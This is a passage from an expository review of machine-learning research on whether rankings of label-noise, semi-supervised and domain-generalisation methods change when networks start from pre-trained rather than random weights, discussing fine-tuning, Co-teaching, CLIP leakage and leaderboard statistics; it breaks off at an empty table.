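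Most of that loss comes from one dataset, KITTI, though. Without its two settings, SoftMatch loses only 0.7 points on DINOv2. With ten labelled images per class on KITTI, labelled-only training scored 71.7% and SoftMatch 27.9%, but both scores come from one random draw of 40 labelled images.

In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distrust that result. To test whether AI agents could write better semi-supervised programs, they reran the existing methods for comparison in the same 12 settings, with three random draws each. In that KITTI setting, their best labelled-only configuration averaged 45.7%, far below the 71.7% from the single draw. SoftMatch beat labelled-only training in eight of the 12 settings, and by 5.0 points on average.

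Lin and colleagues used the test results to pick each method's best configuration, including its checkpoint. This usually favours the method with more configurations to pick from. They had trained 144 labelled-only models per setting and only 18 with SoftMatch, so SoftMatch won despite having fewer options. In practice, though, a team can't choose by test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' label-free rule came within 2.6 points of the best configuration on average when tuning one method at a time. When Lin and colleagues used the same kind of rule to choose among all the methods at once, the result was about 13 points below the best. Labelled-only training may therefore remain a sensible choice for a team with few labels, even if SoftMatch's best configuration is more accurate.

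Unlabelled images can still help a pre-trained network. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a checkpoint with both LoRA and AdaptFormer, combined the two resulting networks' predictions into labels for the unlabelled images, and trained a fresh copy of the checkpoint on those labels. This beat training on labelled images alone by 0.7 to 6.3 points, depending on the checkpoint and the tuning method. Combining predictions from two different checkpoints raised the gain to between 4.8 and 9.8 points, but the network was also learning from the second checkpoint's pre-training.

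### What the three designs can show

Lee and colleagues ran the same methods from random and pre-trained weights, but they also changed the network and usually the image size. Their main comparison shows that a ranking of methods from a typical from-scratch experiment can fail to hold in a typical pre-trained one, but not how much of the change comes from the weights. The 2019 results for Forward Correction have a milder version of this problem, because the learning rate changed along with the method.

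Self pre-training comes much closer to isolating the effect of the starting weights, since the network and the data stay the same. But its results apply more narrowly. Most teams download a checkpoint, which is useful partly because of the outside data that self pre-training leaves out. A label-noise experiment could use both kinds of weights. It could, for example, test Forward Correction from each of the starting points in *Pre-train to Gain* to see whether the method loses on CIFAR-100 only when the weights come from ImageNet or with any good starting weights.

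Zhang and colleagues included no networks trained from scratch, so their results can't show that pre-training reduced the value of unlabelled images. Zoph and colleagues did find such a reduction for self-training in object detection, a different task. The 2025 study measures whether a method is worth adding to a particular checkpoint, as do the main experiments on TURN, LiNC and LAFT. This is the most useful of the three designs for a team that has already chosen its checkpoint, but the KITTI results show how much the answer can change with a different sample of 40 labelled images.

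## Why would different starting weights change the ranking?

There are at least five possible explanations. Pre-training may already provide the benefit that a method is meant to add. A method may damage good pre-trained features. Fine-tuning may end before the network memorises wrong labels, so correcting for them has little effect. Methods that need two different networks may work less well when both start from the same checkpoint. A method may also be run with settings that suit training from scratch but not fine-tuning.

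More than one of these causes can apply at once. Redundancy, short training and lost diversity mainly shrink a method's gain. Damaged features and unsuitable settings can also make the method perform worse than the baseline, as Forward Correction did on CIFAR-100.

### Pre-training may already do the method's job

Suppose method A corrects 1,000 of a network's mistakes on the test photographs when the network is trained from scratch, and method B corrects 600. Pre-training alone corrects 800 of the mistakes that A corrects, but only 100 of those that B corrects. If each method corrects the same photographs from either starting point, A adds 200 corrections to the pre-trained network and B adds 500. B now ranks first, although both methods still help.

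If substitution is the explanation, a method's gain should shrink most when the checkpoint suits the task. The results for last-layer retraining (DFR) fit this prediction well. Switching to weights pre-trained on Instagram pictures removed most of DFR's gain on Waterbirds but much less of its gain on chest X-rays. S4's hand-designed starting values also became largely unnecessary after self pre-training.

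*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that better pre-training should make methods aimed at extrapolation redundant, while methods aimed at bias should keep their gain. Pre-training can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike those in its training set, but it doesn't correct biases in that set, such as a background that usually appears with one class. Waterbirds doesn't fit this rule neatly, because its misleading backgrounds are a bias, yet a better checkpoint greatly improved the worst-group accuracy of plain training.

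Pre-training supplies more than features. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut images into blocks, shuffled the blocks and trained networks on the result. With photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of ImageNet weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the advantage comes from recognising shapes and textures. With quick sketches, the relative advantage did not shrink, and pre-trained networks still learned faster than randomly initialised ones even when the researchers shuffled individual pixels. A method that mainly speeds up learning could therefore also become redundant.

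To test whether pre-training substitutes for the method, a researcher could train four networks, with and without the method, from scratch and from pre-trained weights, and compare their mistakes image by image. If it does, the pre-trained baseline should already be right on most of the images that the method corrects when training from scratch, and more often than expected from its overall accuracy. Comparing the networks at their best epochs would help prevent differences in training time from producing the same pattern.

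### Fine-tuning can damage good features

Kumar and colleagues explained how fine-tuning can spoil good features using a model with two layers and no other complications:

f(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*.

Here *B* turns the input *x* into features, and *v* is the final layer. Pre-training provides a good *B*. Linear probing changes only *v*, while fine-tuning changes both. The training loss depends on *B* only through the training inputs, so fine-tuning changes how *B* maps the directions found in those inputs but not how it maps any other directions.

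A made-up example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose the right answer is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, and pre-training supplies the single feature *x*₁ + *x*₂, which only needs doubling. In every training example, *x*₂ is zero.

Linear probing learns a final weight of 2 and predicts correctly on every input. Fine-tuning starts with a final weight of zero and adjusts both that weight and the coefficient of *x*₁ in very small steps. It ends with the feature 1.6*x*₁ + *x*₂ and a final weight of 1.25, so it predicts 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂. This fits the training data perfectly, but for an input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 it gives 1.25 instead of 2. LP-FT is designed to avoid this problem by starting fine-tuning from the final weight that linear probing found. In this example, the training error is then already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

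Kumar and colleagues proved a general version. Under mild conditions, as the pre-trained features approach perfection,

(error of linear probing) / (error of fine-tuning) → 0

on data that includes directions missing from the training set. This holds at every moment of fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't help. On inputs like the training data, the result goes the other way. If the features are slightly wrong, fine-tuning can adjust them and linear probing can't.

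Deep networks behaved in much the same way. These are average accuracies over six datasets and ten shifted test sets:

| Procedure | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, even when the researchers used the shifted test images to choose fine-tuning's learning rate and stopping point. The exceptions also fit the theory. Fine-tuning beat linear probing by 92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected in almost the same way as CIFAR-10, and by 71% to 66% on a shifted animal dataset when training started from a weaker checkpoint.

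The measurements of the features are less striking. On the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved farther, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas in the two-layer model some directions don't move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features by only about 0.001.

None of this involves a robustness method, so to explain a reversal we also have to assume that the method pushes the weights further than plain fine-tuning does, or in a worse direction. Random weights contain no good features to lose, so the method would do this damage only after pre-training, where it could turn a gain into a loss.

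The strongest evidence comes from work on adversarial robustness. Hua and colleagues found that ordinary full fine-tuning destroyed nearly all of a robust checkpoint's resistance to attack, while linear probing didn't. The evidence is weaker for label noise, where the test images usually resemble the training images. Ahn and colleagues saw classes blend together in the features, but 90% of the labels were wrong in that case.

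To check whether a method has damaged the features, a researcher could freeze the backbones trained with and without it, then fit a new final layer to each using correct labels. This takes fairly little compute. If Forward Correction had damaged the features, its backbone would still do worse, but most of the difference would disappear if a poor estimate of the corruption matrix had mainly harmed the final layer.

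### Fine-tuning may stop before the network memorises wrong labels

In the 2019 study, Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks from scratch for 100 epochs but fine-tuned pre-trained ones for only ten. A network trained so briefly may not have memorised many wrong labels, so a method that prevents memorisation would have little effect. Timing does matter for pre-trained networks, since most of LiNC's gain on medical images disappeared when measured at the best epoch.

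For language models, pre-training also seems to delay memorisation. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to find names in text after scrambling up to half of the labels. Its scores on both training and validation data rose quickly, then stayed almost level for several epochs before it started to memorise the wrong labels. During the level phase, 30% noise lowered its validation score by just 0.9 points. At 50% noise, a simple rule that split the training examples into high and low losses found the wrong labels with an F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of about 98%.

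A BERT with random weights had no level phase. This helps explain why noise-handling methods added so little to BERT when training stopped near its peak. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the methods kept BERT from memorising noise later in training but didn't raise the peak much.

The explanation works less well for images. Tänzer and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, and it started memorising wrong labels immediately. Forward Correction's reversal happened in a setting much closer to this one than to BERT's. Pre-training may still have helped the 2019 network by letting it finish training in ten epochs, but the network can't have relied on a long period without memorisation like BERT's.

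The kind of label error matters too. *NoiseBench* (2024) tests how well models learn to find names in text when the labels come from crowd workers, simple rules or language models. Networks memorised these real errors immediately, but memorised simulated errors only later. When trained on one set of crowd labels, a smaller relative of BERT overfitted whether it started from pre-trained or random weights.

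A model can take a long time to memorise wrong labels when the correct labels follow an exact rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on addition problems, some with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the right sum for nearly all of the mislabelled training examples, though they had never been shown the right answers to those problems. They memorised the wrong answers later.

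If short training is the cause, the method's gain should grow when fine-tuning continues past its usual end, and its gain from scratch should shrink when training stops at the best epoch. Recording the accuracy of all four networks after every epoch would test both predictions. If substitution is the cause, the two gains should still differ when each network stops at its best epoch.

### Two networks from one checkpoint may be too alike

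Co-teaching depends on its two networks making different mistakes. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, start the two networks from different random weights. For each small batch of training images, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Each network calculates its loss on every image in the batch.
2. Each network selects the images on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network updates its weights using the images that the *other* network selected.

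The share of images that each network keeps in epoch *T* is

R(*T*) = 1 − τ min(*T*/*T*_k, 1),

where τ is normally the share of wrong labels and *T*_k is 10. With 45% wrong labels and batches of 128, each network keeps about 99 images at epoch 5 and about 70 from epoch 10 onwards. It can keep more at first because it hasn't yet memorised the wrong labels.

If a single network selects its own training images and accepts a frog labelled "cat", it learns from that image and becomes more likely to accept it again. A second network with different weaknesses may reject the frog. Two networks with identical weights and no random elements would select the same images, so exchanging their selections would not help. When two pre-trained networks are fine-tuned, their starting weights normally differ only in the new final layers.

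Han and colleagues' results from scratch give an idea of what is at stake. They compared Co-teaching with self-paced MentorNet, which selects low-loss images with one network. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs:

| Wrong labels | Plain training | One network selects | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, each class moved to one other | 49.50 | 58.14 | 72.62 |
| 50%, spread evenly | 48.87 | 71.10 | 74.02 |
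| 20%, spread evenly | 76.25 | 80.76 | 82.32 |

If pre-training removed all the diversity and changed nothing else, Co-teaching should fall to about the level of one network selecting for itself. It would lose 14 points in the top row but at most 3 in the others. It would still beat plain training in all three rows, so losing diversity alone shouldn't put it below the baseline. The drop could easily change its rank among other methods, though.

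There is good evidence that a shared checkpoint makes networks more alike. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint made similar mistakes and had similar features. On clip art, the distance between their weights was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from random weights. Moving in a straight line from one fine-tuned network's weights to the other's caused no drop in accuracy, so the two were in the same "basin", or region of good solutions. Accuracy did drop between networks trained from scratch, even when they started from the *same* random weights, so a shared starting point kept networks in the same basin only when it was pre-trained.

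However, language models can end up in a small set of basins instead of a single one, according to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022).

The resulting loss of accuracy can be modest. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, averaged the predictions of five fine-tuned networks. Starting from five separately pre-trained checkpoints instead of one raised accuracy from 85.65% to 86.82% on CIFAR-100, and by between 0.2 and 2.4 points across three datasets and two kinds of pre-training. However, averaging predictions uses diversity differently from Co-teaching.

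Networks trained from scratch don't stay diverse for long either. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) showed in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* that Co-teaching's two networks gradually come to agree even when they start from different random weights. They addressed this by training only on images the networks disagree about. *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* (2022) also found that disagreement fell during Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Pre-training may therefore remove an advantage that was already temporary.

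The most direct test used DivideMix, which also trains two networks. Zhou, Ge and Wu (2021), in *Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels*, built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 30% of the images belonged to none of the classes and another 30% had the wrong class. They varied the starting weights and the warm-up, the plain training that comes before DivideMix starts sorting images:

| Starting weights | 5 warm-up epochs | Longer warm-up |
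|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.22 | 67.94 |
| One self-supervised checkpoint for both networks | 67.42 | 68.22 |
| Two different self-supervised checkpoints | 68.34 | 68.38 |

The longer warm-up lasted 30 epochs for models that started from random weights. For models that started from the checkpoints, it was 30 epochs with the backbone frozen, followed by five ordinary epochs.

Using two checkpoints instead of one added 0.9 points with the short warm-up and 0.2 with the longer warm-up, and the 0.2 could easily be chance. The table from Zhou and colleagues suggests that diversity matters only a little here, although they called it essential. One shared checkpoint also beat two sets of random weights, so the benefit of good features outweighed the loss of diversity.

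*ConceptRM*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), aims to filter out bad comments that language models make when they review code. The researchers argue that identical pre-trained weights undermine the differences between networks that Co-teaching needs, and that using random weights to make the networks differ could destroy what they learned in pre-training. They therefore varied the data instead, training six models on sets in which between 0% and 50% of the "good" comments were ones that users had ignored. They then used 100 expert-labelled comments to choose which models to combine.

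*ConceptRM* reduced false alarms compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Its main comparisons were with that baseline and prompted language models, so they don't show how well standard Co-teaching would have done starting from one checkpoint.

Results for Co-teaching on BERT don't settle the question. According to *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning With Noisy Labels* (2022), Co-teaching beat plain BERT on film reviews with 45% wrong labels but did worse on news articles with 70% wrong labels. Selecting low-loss examples could explain the better result on film reviews, even if differences between Co-teaching's two networks contributed nothing.

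A better experiment would run Co-teaching twice, once with both networks starting from the same checkpoint and once with each starting from its own, where the two checkpoints differ only in their pre-training seed. It would also train a single network that selects its own images. If lost diversity is the cause, Co-teaching's lead over the single network should shrink with the shared checkpoint and recover with the separate ones. If substitution is the cause, the lead should be about the same in both cases. Sadrtdinov and colleagues pre-trained five suitable checkpoints of each kind, and *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) used different pre-trained checkpoints to make ensembles more diverse.

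### Settings chosen for training from scratch may not suit fine-tuning

A method can also rank lower after pre-training because nobody has adjusted its settings for fine-tuning. Co-teaching takes ten epochs to reach its full drop rate, a schedule chosen for 200-epoch runs. In a ten-epoch fine-tuning run, it would reach that rate only at the end. A poor result would then be weak evidence of how Co-teaching performs with a suitable schedule.

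Such settings can matter more than the choice of method. When Han and colleagues varied τ on images of handwritten digits with 45% wrong labels, accuracy was 66.7% with τ at half the true noise rate, 87.6% at the true rate, 97.9% at 1.25 times the rate and 69.5% at 1.5 times. Changing *T*_k between 5 and 15 made almost no difference. These runs started from random weights, so they don't show whether pre-training changes the best value of τ.

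*Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) reports that the best length for the phase-in changed with the noise level on other data. The researchers therefore made Co-teaching easier to use by starting it from networks they had already trained, which they found more accurate and more stable than starting from random weights.

The DivideMix table shows how training settings can exaggerate the effect of pre-training. When both had five warm-up epochs, networks started from one shared checkpoint beat those started from random weights by 1.2 points. With the longer warm-ups, they led by only 0.3 points. Giving the longer warm-up only to the pre-trained networks would have produced a lead of 2.0 points.

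Learning rates are an obvious possible cause. In one of Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments, a base rate of 0.1 made fine-tuning on chest X-rays fail. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that high rates or long training cycles moved networks out of the region around the checkpoint, which lowered their accuracy. Poor settings can therefore damage pre-trained features, so feature damage and poor tuning can overlap as explanations. Both are plausible for Forward Correction's reversal, because its pre-trained runs used ten times the learning rate of their uncorrected baseline.

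The stopping point is a setting too, and it can change how robust a network looks. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured "effective robustness", which is how far a network's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds what its accuracy on the original test set would predict. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, they fitted the prediction to a large group of existing networks:

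logit(shifted accuracy) ≈ 0.83 × logit(original accuracy) − 0.47,

where logit(*a*) = log[*a*/(1 − *a*)]. A network that scores 90% on CIFAR-10 should score about 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1. If it actually scores 82%, its effective robustness is 2.5 points.

For pre-trained networks, this extra robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and had disappeared by the end, on CIFAR-10.1 and on ImageNetV2, a similar re-collected test set for ImageNet. Networks with random starting weights showed no significant extra robustness at any point. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, another shifted test set, the pre-trained networks kept some of it to the end.

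A method could therefore rank higher just because it slows fine-tuning and leaves the network closer to its peak effective robustness. But stopping at that peak isn't necessarily best, since accuracy on both the original and the shifted images kept rising as effective robustness fell. The ranking of two methods could reverse depending on whether they are compared on effective robustness or accuracy.

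Feature damage doesn't fully explain why effective robustness fades. A CLIP network with only its final layer trained on ImageNet had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, though its backbone was unchanged. Andreassen and colleagues also tried mixing ImageNet images back in while fine-tuning a network on CIFAR-10. This kept the network's ImageNet accuracy at 63% instead of 39%, but didn't preserve any more of its effective robustness.

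A researcher could check whether poor settings caused a reversal by tuning the baseline and the method separately for each set of starting weights, with the same number of trials. The search would include the learning rate and the stopping point. If the method no longer loses to the baseline at a smaller learning rate, the original settings caused the reversal. If it still loses at every reasonable setting, there must be another cause, and the test with frozen backbones and correct labels would show whether the damage is in the features.

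## Can a pre-trained baseline mislead as well?

A pre-trained baseline can also mislead. The checkpoint may have learned from the same kind of images that appear in the test, and researchers may then credit a method with robustness that came from the checkpoint. This argument is most developed in domain generalisation, where researchers try to measure how well a network handles a kind of data missing from its training. The argument is sound, but there is little evidence that this leakage distorts rankings, and random starting weights also distort comparisons.

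### Training on several domains and testing on another

A domain is a source or style of data, such as photographs or pencil sketches. In domain generalisation, a network trains on several domains and then has to classify images from a different one. The team sorting cats and trucks might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test on sketches. Unlike in unsupervised domain adaptation, the team can't train on any sketches, even unlabelled ones. If P_1 to P_M are the distributions of the training domains, the aim is to find the network *f* that minimises

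E_(x,y)∼P_test [loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

using data from P_1 to P_M alone.

PACS, a common benchmark, has about 10,000 images of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles, test on the fourth and average the results over the four possible test styles. They have proposed many algorithms for this task, but *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recounts that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the prominent ones on several benchmarks when a framework called DomainBed standardised the evaluation.

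The formal aim does not specify starting weights. The original PACS baseline was a network pre-trained on ImageNet with labels, and later researchers started from the same kind of network so that their results would be comparable. Researchers have since come to rely more on pre-trained checkpoints. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from methods that learn general features from the training domains to methods that preserve what a pre-trained network can already do.

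### The case for random weights

Suppose method A learns what all cats have in common from photographs, paintings and cartoons, while method B mostly keeps the weights close to a checkpoint already trained on thousands of cat sketches. B could easily score higher on sketches, although it learned nothing about them from the three training domains. If both methods start from random weights, B has no useful pre-training to preserve, so the comparison measures what each method learned from the training data.

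In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) define leakage as information meant only for deployment becoming available during development. They point out that adding a checkpoint to an experiment in effect adds the whole dataset it was trained on.

A strong checkpoint can also leave too little room for improvement to measure. A linear classifier on ImageNet features already gets 97.7% of the PACS photographs right, so no method can improve on its accuracy on those photographs by more than 2.3 percentage points.

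How much of a checkpoint's apparent robustness comes from training on the test domain? Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured this for CLIP. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural photographs, "renditions" (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous. They used 13,000 of these to train classifiers that could sort the rest of a 200-million-image collection. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on benchmarks from which they had removed misplaced images:

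| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP is trained without renditions, it loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. Removing near-copies of the test images isn't enough to keep renditions out of the training data. An earlier dataset cleaned this way still contained at least 11 million renditions.

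This is strong evidence that a CLIP baseline's score on sketches isn't mainly generalisation from photographs, although some of it may be generalisation from other styles. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP did better on a domain left out of its training when the training domains were more diverse. Neither study compares robustness methods, so neither can show that leakage changes which method scores best.

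### Does a win for linear probing reveal leakage?

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for leakage by comparing linear probing with full fine-tuning. Linear probing depends more on the checkpoint, while fine-tuning makes more use of the training domains. They reasoned that if linear probing scores higher, the test accuracy comes mostly from the checkpoint.

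They used a ResNet-50 pre-trained with labels on ImageNet. They measured how far each test domain is from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of two image collections and is lower when the collections are more alike.

| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
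| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Linear probing performed best on the three domains closest to ImageNet but was far from the best on the most distant ones. On four test domains that resemble ImageNet, accuracy also rose as the researchers froze more of the network.

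This shows that much of the performance comes from the checkpoint when the test images resemble ImageNet, though that is not necessarily leakage. Kumar and colleagues proved that good pre-trained features can be enough for linear probing to outperform fine-tuning on shifted data, even if those features contain nothing specific about the test set. Pre-training is meant to help a network recognise chairs in new photographs by learning from other photographs of chairs. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the ImageNet classes that overlapped with CIFAR-10, pre-training kept most of its benefit.

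When Yu and colleagues switched to self-supervised checkpoints, linear probing was no longer the best method, which they took as a sign of less leakage. Self-supervised pre-training can leak less because it doesn't use the labels, but its features may also suit a linear classifier less well, or the probes may have needed better tuning. On OfficeHome, linear probing scored 67.9% with the label-based ResNet-50, 43.4% with the self-supervised MoCo-v2 and only 7.5% with SimCLR-v2, which is also self-supervised. Fine-tuning the SimCLR-v2 network gave 53.8%, so its weights were clearly useful, and the probe's very low score is weak evidence about leakage.

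### Yu and colleagues' leaderboards

Yu and colleagues made two recommendations: to compare algorithms from self-supervised or random weights, and to test each trained network on several domains. They then ranked ten algorithms, including ERM, under the new rules. These five matter most here:

- SWAD averages the network's weights over part of the training run.
- CORAL makes the features of different domains vary in the same way.
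- Fishr does something similar with the gradients, the signals that update the weights.
- RSC switches off the features the network relies on most, which forces it to use others.
- Mixup trains on blends of images.

The table gives each algorithm's rank out of ten, with its gain over ERM in brackets. The pre-trained columns average results over five datasets. The last column averages only DomainNet and NICO++ (objects against different backgrounds), because the other three datasets are too small for training from scratch.

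| Algorithm | ImageNet labels, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3, ViT-B/16 | Random weights, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 (+3.3) | 1 (+3.3) | 1 (+2.0) | 2 (+5.2) |
| CORAL | 2 (+1.3) | 3 (+2.1) | 3 (+0.1) | 9 (−1.1) |
| Fishr | 3 (+0.6) | 8 (−0.3) | 6 (0.0) | 4 (+0.2) |
| Mixup | 5 (0.0) | 4 (+0.6) | 4 (+0.1) | 1 (+5.5) |
| RSC | 7 (−0.6) | 2 (+2.2) | 2 (+0.2) | 3 (+1.1) |

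With self-supervised weights, RSC rises from seventh to second and Fishr drops from third to eighth or sixth, depending on the weights. SWAD leads all three pre-trained leaderboards. Yu and colleagues write that it also leads when networks are trained from scratch, but Mixup is slightly ahead in their detailed results.

They compared whole leaderboards using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The leaderboard for networks trained from scratch correlated at 0.261 with the leaderboard for label-based weights, 0.576 with the one for MoCo-v2 and 0.600 with the one for MoCo-v3. They concluded that self-supervised weights are a better stand-in for training from scratch, and that using label-based weights risks ranking algorithms wrongly.

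### How much weight can the leaderboards bear?

With only ten algorithms, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the three does. The differences between the correlations are even less certain.

The mismatch in datasets doesn't seem to explain the pattern. If we recompute the correlations using only DomainNet and NICO++, they are 0.26, 0.49 and 0.71. The last is significant at the 5% level, but four of the ten algorithms have the same average on the MoCo-v3 network, so very small changes in those averages could alter it.

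Fishr, one of the paper's main examples, is evidence against its argument. Fishr ranks third with label-based weights and fourth when trained from scratch, so its label-based rank is closer to its from-scratch rank than either of its self-supervised ranks is.

Many of the margins are tiny. The algorithms ranked second to seventh with MoCo-v3 are within 0.4 points of one another, and those ranked fifth to ninth with MoCo-v2 are within 0.7. The MoCo-v2 leaderboard lists SagNet, another of the ten algorithms, at 59.2 on OfficeHome, but its four domain scores average 61.2. Using 61.2 would move SagNet from ninth to seventh.

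The leaderboards differ in more than their starting weights. Yu and colleagues took most of the label-based scores from earlier work, which tested on one domain at a time and tried 20 settings for each of three random seeds. For the new leaderboards, they tried ten settings once, and on DomainNet and NICO++ they held out two domains at a time. They also changed the range of settings for an algorithm called MMD, because its training loss did not fall with the original range. MMD then rose from tenth to fifth with MoCo-v2, mostly because its DomainNet score rose from 23.4 to 39.3. Better settings are a more natural explanation for that gain than less leakage.

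RSC's rise is more convincing. With MoCo-v2 it beats ERM by 1.2 to 3.1 points on each of the five datasets, whereas with label-based weights it trails ERM by 0.6 points on average. RSC has its own leakage problem, though. Mucsányi and colleagues use it as their case study because its inventors chose how to switch off features by comparing accuracy on the PACS test domains. That can't explain its gains on the other four datasets, but it shows that leakage can enter through tuning as well as pre-training.

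Random starting weights do not prevent leakage through tuning, so Yu and colleagues also recommend using several test domains. On one half of NICO++, choosing settings by test accuracy instead of validation accuracy raised the score by 1.26 points with one test domain, and by 0.72 points when the same settings had to be used for three. Even 0.72 points is larger than many of the gaps between algorithms.

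### What the scratch leaderboard gets wrong

Rankings from networks trained from scratch can be a poor guide for anyone who fine-tunes. CORAL ranks ninth from scratch but second or third on all three pre-trained networks. Mixup's gain on NICO++ is 9.7 points from scratch, 1.4 with label-based weights and 0.2 with MoCo-v3. The same kinds of change appeared earlier with label noise and adversarial training.

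Training from scratch removes leakage through pre-training, but the resulting leaderboard may not be a purer measure of generalisation to new domains, because it can also reflect how well each method copes with too little data. On NICO++, ERM scores 49.1% from scratch and 77.5% with label-based weights. A network trained from scratch on fewer than 90,000 images has to learn edges, textures and shapes as well as what stays the same across backgrounds. Mixup gives it more varied images to learn from, which may account for some of Mixup's 9.7-point gain.

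### Splitting the test images instead

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, kept the checkpoint and divided the test data. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and it learns to give an image and its caption similar features. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well CLIP had matched each test image to its correct label. If *u* is the image's features and *v* is the features of a text such as "a photo of a cat", the alignment score is

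*u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

They dropped images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often had the class name written in the picture. They split the rest into two groups at 0.21. They trained each method on the full training domains, so only the test images differ between the columns below. The figures are averages over five datasets, including PACS and OfficeHome.

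| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO (keeps features close to CLIP's) | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MPA (averages weights during training) | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood (keeps weights and outputs close to CLIP's) | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO and MPA together | 84.1 | 57.2 |
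| Training on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Every method does badly on the poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly rely on what CLIP already learned and add few general features from the training domains.

Much of the shortfall comes from one dataset, Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. On its poorly aligned images, the best method scores 24.9%, compared with 83.2% for a network that also trained on the test location. Without Terra Incognita, the contrast between well-aligned and poorly aligned images remains but is much smaller than in the averages that include it. CLIPood is then 0.4 points behind such a network on well-aligned images and 7.6 points behind on poorly aligned ones. On the poorly aligned part of OfficeHome, it is 2 points ahead.

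Poorly aligned images may also be harder to classify. The alignment score tends to be lower when the object takes up less of the picture, and even after training on the test domain, accuracy is 15 points lower on these images. Teterwak and colleagues set the threshold at 0.21 because one method's accuracy began to climb there, so low accuracy below it is partly a result of how the images were split.

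Their results are fairly reassuring about whether leakage changes the *ranking* of methods. CLIPood beats ERM by 13.6 points on well-aligned images and by 10.1 on poorly aligned ones, although it removes 47% of ERM's errors on the well-aligned images and only 19% on the others. The order of the 12 methods they fine-tuned, counting ERM and two combinations, is almost the same on both sets of images, with a rank correlation of 0.94. MIRO and MPA swap places, but by small margins. The methods that stay close to CLIP mostly keep their lead on images CLIP hadn't already mastered, which suggests that they aren't winning only because CLIP had mastered the test images. However, all 12 methods started from CLIP, so the order might be different with a checkpoint that had never trained on such images.

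### Making a checkpoint forget

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make an existing CLIP network forget a domain, because retraining CLIP without that domain is expensive. They trained the network until a classifier could no longer distinguish the features of DomainNet images from those of random noise, while also training it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. They then fine-tuned the original and altered networks on ImageNet and tested both on 33 datasets.

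The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter, which trains only small added layers.

| Test images | Original, fine-tuning | Original, adapter | After forgetting, fine-tuning | After forgetting, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
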